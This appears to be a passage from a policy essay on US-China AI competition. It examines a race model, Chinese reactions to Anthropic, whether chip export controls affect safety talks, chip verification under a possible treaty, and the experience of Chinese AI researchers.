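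The passage Ding quotes is about the number of teams, not the size of the lead. When each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take big risks and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. When the teams know each other's capability, a longer lead makes the winner safer if enmity stays the same, as Anthropic claims. The model's treatment of enmity would have supported Ding's argument better than the passage he quotes.

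Armstrong and colleagues call the model simple and list refinements it lacks, such as uncertain information and levels of enmity that vary between teams. It also leaves out government regulation, war, and copying between teams. Nobody has measured e for the United States or China, so the numbers above only illustrate the relationship.

The leading AI developer's safety depends on its lead over the second-place developer, which is usually another American company, and chip controls do not widen that lead. The lead over China becomes the relevant one only if Washington binds all American companies to the same safety rules, so that they no longer have to race each other.

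The algebra also shows that the follower's enmity limits the leader, since the follower decides whether to overtake. If the United States leads, that limit depends on how bad Beijing thinks an American victory would be.

### How China received Anthropic's statements

Chinese commentators wrote a great deal about Anthropic, most of it critical. After the company stopped serving Chinese-owned businesses in September 2025, China's *Science and Technology Daily* launched a column against the "demonizing" of scientific cooperation. The first article was Liang and Hu (2025), *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*.

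Anthropic's distillation accusations of February 2026 drew a worse reaction in China. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, commentators repeatedly used the phrase "the thief crying thief", since Anthropic had trained its own models on other people's writing. The news site 36Kr called the accusations a lobbying document, timed to help Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. When the US government blacklisted the company days later, many people on Chinese social media enjoyed the irony that a firm known for treating China as a threat might get a label previously reserved for companies like Huawei.

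The Atlantic Council's *Chinese narratives around Anthropic highlight contradictions for the US* found a more substantial argument in the Chinese press. Several commentators thought Anthropic had brought the trouble on itself by telling Washington that AI was a matter of national security, which strengthened the government's claim to control the technology, including Anthropic's own. They cited Amodei's comparison of chip sales to arming North Korea.

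Some commentators understood Anthropic better. A column on the news site Guancha, translated by ChinaTalk, argued that Amodei's main worry is that powerful AI is dangerous in anyone's hands. It acknowledged that Anthropic had joined the American rivalry with China but traced this to a fear that dangerous abilities would spread, and noted that the company had also refused the American military. China's defense ministry criticized the Pentagon's position in that dispute, warning that unrestricted military AI could lead to a "Terminator"-like world, according to The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026).

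Official criticism became more direct in the weeks before Xi Jinping's September visit to Washington. Yuyuantantian, a social media account that is linked to China's state broadcaster and often signals official thinking, accused Anthropic of bad behavior and set conditions for talks on AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). The account wanted the United States to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. Amodei had been asking the US government for something similar since June.

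Two weeks later, Amodei published his call for a slowdown. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state-run newspaper, described it as a "Cold War playbook" full of measures to contain China. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance. Amodei had written that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but the Chinese response focused on the restrictions rather than the offer to cooperate.

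These reactions show that Anthropic has a bad reputation in China. They are weaker evidence that it has increased Beijing's enmity as the model defines it, because state media routinely attack American critics and both ministries had many other reasons to complain. None of these sources reports a Chinese decision to build AI faster because of something Anthropic wrote.

Beijing's known countermeasures followed American policy. According to Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, metals used in chipmaking, in retaliation for American controls. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a snowball effect in which each American restriction leads China to look for more leverage, possibly even around Taiwan. This supports the third link of the charge, but it points to the controls as the main cause and the rhetoric around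 them as a lesser one. Advocates who helped bring about the controls share responsibility for China's response, even if their tone was polite.

What American officials say can matter, though. In the best-documented case, Howard Lutnick's remark about getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American chips reportedly led Chinese officials to discourage purchases of the H20. Lutnick was defending chip sales at the time, so dropping the controls would not by itself make American statements less insulting.

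Some evidence also supports the fourth link. Samm Sacks, of the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's account, and Anthropic did not write the plan, but it shows how talk of a race could weaken the people in China whose success American safety advocates most need.

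### An older rivalry, and the party and the people

The simplest reply to the charge is that the rivalry predates the advocacy. China published its plan to lead the world in AI in 2017, four years before Anthropic was founded, and the first Trump administration was already restricting Huawei and China's access to chipmaking equipment. Even if Anthropic had kept quiet after DeepSeek's success, Trump would still have talked about winning, Congress would have had its China hawks, and China would have wanted its own chips.

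Anthropic therefore did not start the rivalry. It is harder to tell whether the company made it worse, but it probably had little effect on Beijing's general view of the United States. It may have had more effect on how Chinese officials see AI safety. Unlike security conservatives, who never claimed to speak for all humanity, Anthropic warns of a danger to everyone, and it does so in the same essays that set out its plans to hold China back. A Chinese official who already suspects that safety is a cover for containment will find many passages in those essays to support that view.

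Anthropic also replies that it objects to the ruling party, not to Chinese people. Its announcement of the 2028 paper names "authoritarian governments like the Chinese Communist Party" as the concern, and Amodei has praised DeepSeek's researchers. The distinction appears sincere, and it probably helps with Chinese scientists, as the Guancha column suggests. But it cannot reassure the officials who decide how China responds, because they belong to the party.

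Anthropic's own rules also blur the distinction between the Chinese government and Chinese people. Its ban on Chinese-owned companies applies even to a private firm whose staff have no connection to the party. The ban is defensible on security grounds, but an engineer in Hangzhou loses access to Claude whether Anthropic objects to her or to her government.

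## Whether chip controls damage cooperation on AI risk

Amodei's September plan ends with Washington and Beijing coordinating how fast they develop AI, and MIRI's plan depends on such coordination from the start. The third charge against the safety advocates is that chip controls prevent such an agreement by destroying trust the two governments will need. Many advocates believe instead that Beijing will accept limits only under pressure. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether controls or negotiations should come first.

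### Controls first or talks first

A 2026 exchange on the EA Forum set out both positions, after Washington had eased the controls. The critic who began it thinks that superintelligence may be near, that the right response is an international pause, and that hostile acts over AI make a pause less likely. An advocate who works on export control policy replied that a pause needs leverage. The advocate argued that Beijing will agree to stop only if it expects to lose the race otherwise, so selling it chips beforehand would remove its reason to sign, and that countries disarm as part of a treaty rather than before it. The advocate also thought that the controls had already done their diplomatic damage, and that lifting them would give up the advantage without restoring trust.

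The critic answered that reversing a hostile act does restore some trust, much as share prices partly recovered when Trump withdrew some of his tariffs. In the critic's view, the United States already has plenty of ways to put pressure on China, while trust is scarce, so it would be a mistake to give up trust for more pressure. The critic would first offer Beijing an international framework and impose controls only if it refused, publicly giving the refusal as the reason, as Western governments do when they tie their sanctions on Russia to the war in Ukraine.

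Washington can no longer follow that order exactly, because it began the controls in 2022 without such an offer. The closest it could come now would be to name the safety commitments that would get particular controls lifted.

| | Controls first | Talks first |
|---|---|---|
| What Beijing must believe | that it is losing, partly for lack of chips, and that a deal would bring relief | that AI is dangerous enough to justify limits, and that the American offer is sincere |
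| What Washington must do with its advantage | trade it for limits that bind both countries | negotiate seriously, and impose controls quickly if talks fail |
| What happens if this is wrong | China builds its own chips and trusts Washington less | China gets the chips and signs nothing |

The assumption that Beijing thinks it is losing looks doubtful. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed the September talks to Washington's fear that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more restrictions and thought these would only make Chinese companies more self-sufficient. Xiao, in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, similarly attributes American anxiety to a narrowing gap between the two countries' models. State media print what Beijing wants people to think, so they are a poor guide to what its leaders believe in private.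 But those leaders are turning away most of the H200s on offer, which suggests they do not think a shortage of American chips will make them lose the race.

Beijing also has little reason to expect lasting relief. Within two years Washington stopped H20 sales, resumed them, allowed H200 sales and then restricted rented computing power. Chatham House calls this record "inconsistent and mercurial" and worries mainly about its effect on American allies, but a Chinese negotiator would notice it too. If the OVERWATCH Act bars Blackwell sales, a president also could not offer those chips to Beijing in a negotiation unless the final text lets him waive the ban. Advocates who value the controls as leverage should want the law to include that waiver.

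The talks-first position has an equally serious weakness because nobody can take back a chip once it is in a Chinese data center. If talks failed after two years of open sales, new controls would constrain China only as those chips aged. The critic admitted to being far from certain.

### Whether both governments would sign

A calculation with invented numbers shows how leverage and trust interact. Suppose each government values winning the race at 100 and values both losing and a disaster at 0, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Each values an agreement at 40 if the other side keeps it and at 0 if the other side cheats. A government signs if 40 times its trust, meaning the probability it gives to the other side keeping the agreement, is more than the race is worth to it.

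| | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| China's chance of winning, if there is no disaster | 40% | 20% |
| What the race is worth to Beijing | 20 | 10 |
| Trust Beijing needs before it will sign | over 50% | over 25% |
| What the race is worth to Washington | 30 | 40 |
| Trust Washington needs before it will sign | over 75% | will not sign |

Advocates argue that because the controls halve China's chance of winning, Beijing needs only half as much trust in Washington to sign an agreement. This holds unless the controls also reduce Beijing's trust by more than half. But the controls make the race more attractive to Washington, which now has no reason to sign even if it trusts Beijing completely. Washington would sign only if it thought the race more dangerous. If the chance of disaster were 75%, the race would be worth 20 to Washington even with the controls, and it would sign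 if its trust in Beijing were above 50%.

The critic made a similar point without the arithmetic. The critic argued that China will not accept permanent inferiority, partly because its official history centers on a century of humiliation by more advanced powers. A pause would therefore have to leave the two countries equal, and the larger the American lead, the more Washington would have to give up. The critic suggested that this may be why the Cold War's nuclear arms treaties came only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

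How Washington would use a larger lead therefore matters at least as much as how Beijing would respond to it. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. The critic had wondered whether he might become more open to restraining the AI companies after the November elections. But on November 19 he told other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump has shown no sign of wanting to trade the lead for limits, though a later president might.

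Another participant in the exchange defended the controls without relying on leverage. This participant argued that a cooperative pause is unlikely whatever happens to chips, that easing the controls unilaterally would barely change the odds, and that the controls help in the more likely case that there is no agreement. This is the buffer argument again, and it is a better defense than the leverage argument because it does not require Trump to want a deal, though it does require American companies to use their lead for safety. The critic accepted that controls help if an American lead is the main hope, but feared that they would damage future negotiations.

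### What happened to talks when chip policy changed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in 2024, seven months after the United States had tightened its chip export controls. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains why the talks achieved little. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The United States rejected the idea of trading chips for safety commitments.

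The Geneva meeting is the best evidence for the charge, since the controls gave the Chinese delegation something it wanted to discuss more than safety. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) draw a practical lesson from the meeting, which is that each country should send senior officials together with technical experts and keep export controls off the agenda. The controls did not rule out all agreement that year, since in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

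The loosening of chip controls in 2025 is a rough test of the opposite policy. Trump let H20 sales resume that summer and in December promised to allow sales of the H200, but the two governments held no official dialogue on AI that year. Beijing also did not treat the chips as a favor, and a concession is unlikely to earn much trust if the recipient does not want it. AI Central, a newsletter, describes a customs stalemate in which American rules required the H200s to stay inside China while Beijing told companies to use Nvidia chips only in their operations abroad.

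Trump and Xi discussed AI at their Beijing summit in May 2026. Their delegations discussed a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models, according to TechCentral's *US, China to coordinate on AI threats* (2026). The presidents also agreed to start a dialogue between their governments, but Stan (2026) notes in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that they signed nothing on AI. The Heritage Foundation (2026) found no new export controls among the results. Beijing had wanted to prevent new controls, according to CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*. It therefore had reasons to be agreeable that were unrelated to AI risk.

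After the summit, scholars at Fudan University expected the dialogue to lean toward export controls because each country's trade negotiators were coordinating it. But in September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI incidents, and the two sides kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*.

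Days later, when Xi visited Washington, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence" wherever the Chinese one uses "AI". The White House said the leaders had agreed on the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). By then, senators had arranged to add three new chip bills to the defense bill. Beijing had denounced the bills but still joined the dialogue.

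The clearest test came in November. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, MacCarthy predicted in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (2026) that Washington would tighten its chip controls and that the safety talks would survive. Both predictions came true within a week. The rule on rented computing power took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. According to Bessent, they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

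| Period | American chip policy | AI talks |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | strict, and tightened the previous October | Geneva dialogue makes little progress; leaders agree on human control of nuclear weapons |
| 2025 | H20 stopped, then allowed; H200 promised | no official AI dialogue |
| May 2026 | H200 sales allowed, mostly blocked by Beijing | agreement to start a dialogue |
| September 2026 | three restrictive bills in preparation | dialogue and incident channel announced |
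| November 2026 | large-scale rental restricted | guardrails and human involvement in military decisions |

Cooperation did not increase when chip controls were loosened or decrease when they were tightened. No official talks took place in the year when controls were loosened most, and the most productive three months for talks coincided with new restrictions. This is enough to reject the strong form of the charge, that Beijing will not discuss AI safety while the controls last. It does not show that restrictions help, because much else changed between 2024 and 2026.

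Singer emphasizes what the models could do. By May 2026, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that experts had missed for decades, and Bessent was warning that AI could help people attack American banks. China was also investing more in safety. Shanghai AI Lab had built its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said its results resembled his company's. Both governments therefore had better reasons to talk than they'd had in Geneva, regardless of chip controls. They also wanted to protect a trade truce that expires in January 2027.

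The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that distrust is fundamental, but argues that talks also fail because neither government has agencies able to test models, set thresholds and follow up on what leaders endorse. The incident channel is consistent with this explanation. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

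Five periods are too few to separate these causes, and the periods are not independent, since each meeting built on the one before. Any damage from the November rule may also appear later. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the new chip restrictions could strain the détente.

More importantly, none of these talks required either country to give up much. An incident channel requires almost no concessions, and a promise to keep humans involved is hard to check. Critics mainly fear that controls will make it harder to reach an agreement limiting how powerful AI becomes. Such an agreement would require far more trust, and there is no record of an attempt to reach one. The record also doesn't support the argument that controls give Washington leverage. China has accepted no limit on its AI development after four years of controls, though Washington has never offered to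 lift them in return for one.

Singer, MacCarthy and Schonander all think talks on AI safety should be kept separate from chip controls, and this separation has worked for modest talks. But advocates cannot easily defend both the separation and the claim that controls provide leverage. If Washington will not discuss the controls, Beijing cannot get them lifted by accepting safety limits, though they can still slow China.

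### Mallaby's case for working with Beijing

Sebastian Mallaby, a Council on Foreign Relations fellow who wrote a book about Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, argued in the *New York Times* in April 2026, after visiting four Chinese cities, that the United States should work with China on AI safety because it can't stop China's progress. He thought the two countries were already tied, partly because Chinese companies got around the chip controls by renting data centers abroad, according to a summary of the article, *Op-Ed: For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026). In The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on why the U.S. and China need to talk seriously* (2026), he takes the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union as his model.

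"Dead heat" was an exaggeration. Most estimates at the time put Chinese models at least several months behind, though that gap is small enough that any American pause would have to be short. Mallaby was right about rented chips, but BIS tried to close that loophole with a rule in November. If the rule works, part of his evidence would no longer support his claim that controls cannot succeed.

His proposal is stronger than his argument for it, because an agreement on safety would be worth having even if the controls worked perfectly. A Chinese model two years behind could still help someone make a biological weapon. He wrote before the Beijing summit, and the two governments have since begun the kind of conversation he wanted without settling whether the controls had failed.

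The Cold War also suggests that export controls and agreements are compatible. Chatham House notes that the United States restricted semiconductor technology throughout the Cold War and still signed arms treaties with Moscow. However, those treaties limited weapons that both countries already had. Each side could also check compliance by counting missile silos in satellite images, while an agreement on AI would need some other method of verification.

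### Checking chips under a treaty

If the two countries agreed to train the largest models only in registered data centers, each would declare its data centers and list the chips in them. Trusted servers would then check each chip's location by timing its replies, a method the Chip Security Act allows for catching smugglers. Many missing chips might mean that someone was building a secret data center.

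Inspectors would not have to visit every chip. If 1% of the chips on a register were missing, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of discovering at least one missing chip. But a chip can be where it should be and still be training a forbidden model. Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge describes one proposal for detecting this in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024). An auditor sends puzzles to randomly chosen chips and treats a late answer as a sign that the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing.

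This works only for chips that contain the necessary features and appear on a register. Tighter controls could therefore leave China with smuggled and Chinese-made chips, undermining the treaty the controls are supposed to prepare for. China would have to build the features into its own chips or admit inspectors, and it could refuse both.

Controls also affect how Beijing sees the technology. MacCarthy thinks Chinese officials do not want American chips in their AI systems because the United States could exploit that dependence at any time. Congress is now proposing location checks to enforce a ban on chip exports to China, which makes it harder to present the same checks later as a neutral tool. Some of the features Belfield describes would confirm Chinese officials' suspicion, especially a co-processor that slows or stops the chip unless an outside party keeps renewing its permission to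 run.

Beijing might find the checks easier to accept if they applied equally to both countries, which would mean letting China or an international agency verify chips in American data centers. The Chip Security Act concerns only exported chips, so it would develop some of the technology but leave open whether the United States would submit to the same checks. Advocates who defend chip tracking as preparation for a treaty should say whether they would accept checks on American chips, as MIRI does.

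### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement would let China buy advanced chips if its AI regulation met international standards. He models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members restrict exports of nuclear material to countries that have not accepted international safeguards. An International AI Agency would set the standards and check whether countries met them. Members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries that passed, and a country that failed could try again later.

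He would build it in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity and a place on a register. Reports from six companies would be enough to begin with: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.
2. Sellers and owners keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features. These could confirm a chip's location, limit how fast it exchanges data with other chips so that nobody can join many of them into a training cluster, or require several parties to approve a large training run.
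4. Member states withhold chips from countries that stay outside the agency.

Belfield thinks this could be easier to enforce than the nuclear version, because many steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, while every type of nuclear equipment under comparable controls has at least six. Advanced chips also quickly become outdated, so a country cannot stockpile them for long and has to keep complying.

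He recognizes that China might see the agreement as hostile and that other countries might resent a club that decides who gets chips. He replies that the present controls give China no way to earn the best chips, whereas his agreement would. The agreement is a practical version of the arrangement critics prefer, since it ties the restriction to a refusal that a country can reverse. It would also suit advocates who want leverage, because it gives that leverage a stated purpose.

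When Belfield made the proposal in September 2024, he could assume that China wanted American chips and would remain years away from replacing them. That assumption is weaker now that Beijing has turned away most of the H200s it could have had. Beijing might be more willing to accept Blackwells, and the scale of smuggling shows that Chinese companies would buy them if they could. But an agreement that trades chips for assurances works only if the Chinese government wants the chips, and each year of progress at Huawei makes them less valuable.

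The agreement would also require the United States to let China have the best American chips if China passed the tests. Singer wants the United States to reject any trade of chips for safety, and the coalition behind the chip bills would resist one even more strongly. A security conservative who sees the Chinese state itself as the danger has no reason to find a well-regulated Chinese AI industry acceptable.

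### Chinese researchers

Individuals also cooperate on AI risk, and some of the damage the critics describe is personal. Yao Shunyu, a physicist, joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on the research that led to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He resigned in September 2025, two weeks after the company barred Chinese-owned customers. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributes about 40% of his decision to Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation", and describes the other 60% as more complicated and mostly confidential.

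Yao believed that most of his colleagues would disagree with the phrase, and he still recommended Anthropic to physicists. He then joined Google DeepMind, so Anthropic lost a researcher over its advocacy, but not to a Chinese company. He objected to how Anthropic talked about China, and he didn't mention chips. One resignation cannot show how many others feel the same, particularly among people who never applied.

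Zilan Qian describes a different problem in an essay arguing that people should stop calling export controls "AI safety". According to Silicon Ranch, Qian describes American researchers who shared their work on export controls with Chinese people in the field, or assumed they supported it. Qian asks why anyone would expect a person from China to help with such research, and quotes a saying that "your butt decides your head", meaning that people's opinions depend on their position. Qian thinks the habit makes Chinese colleagues suspicious of safety work in general, including work unrelated to chips.

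Silicon Ranch agrees about the habit but still counts the controls as AI safety. It argues that engagement can continue because different organizations do the two jobs. RAND, for example, works on controls, while METR and Concordia AI talk to Chinese developers, and some of those talks about safety practices have succeeded. The author also finds it condescending to assume that Chinese companies will do nothing about safety unless Westerners persuade them.

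Chinese researchers published about 60% more papers a month on frontier AI safety in April 2026 than in June 2025, according to a Concordia AI finding cited in a September 2026 column in Jewish World Review. The controls evidently did not stop that work, though they could still have made Chinese researchers less willing to share it.

Work on chip controls and dialogue with Chinese experts are less neatly separated than Silicon Ranch suggests. Open Philanthropy has supported CNAS's research on chip smuggling and given it money for meetings with Chinese experts. Anthropic campaigns for the chip bills and says it wants safety talks with Chinese experts, which it expects to go better if America has a large lead. A Chinese researcher who checks who is funding an invitation may well find that the funder also supports export control research.

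Qian's remedy is easy to adopt. Without any change to the rules, American researchers could call the controls security policy and stop asking Chinese colleagues to help. Silicon Ranch would instead widen "AI safety" to include human rights abuses such as mass surveillance. That would make the controls fit the term better, but it would also make it riskier for people in China to say they work on AI safety.
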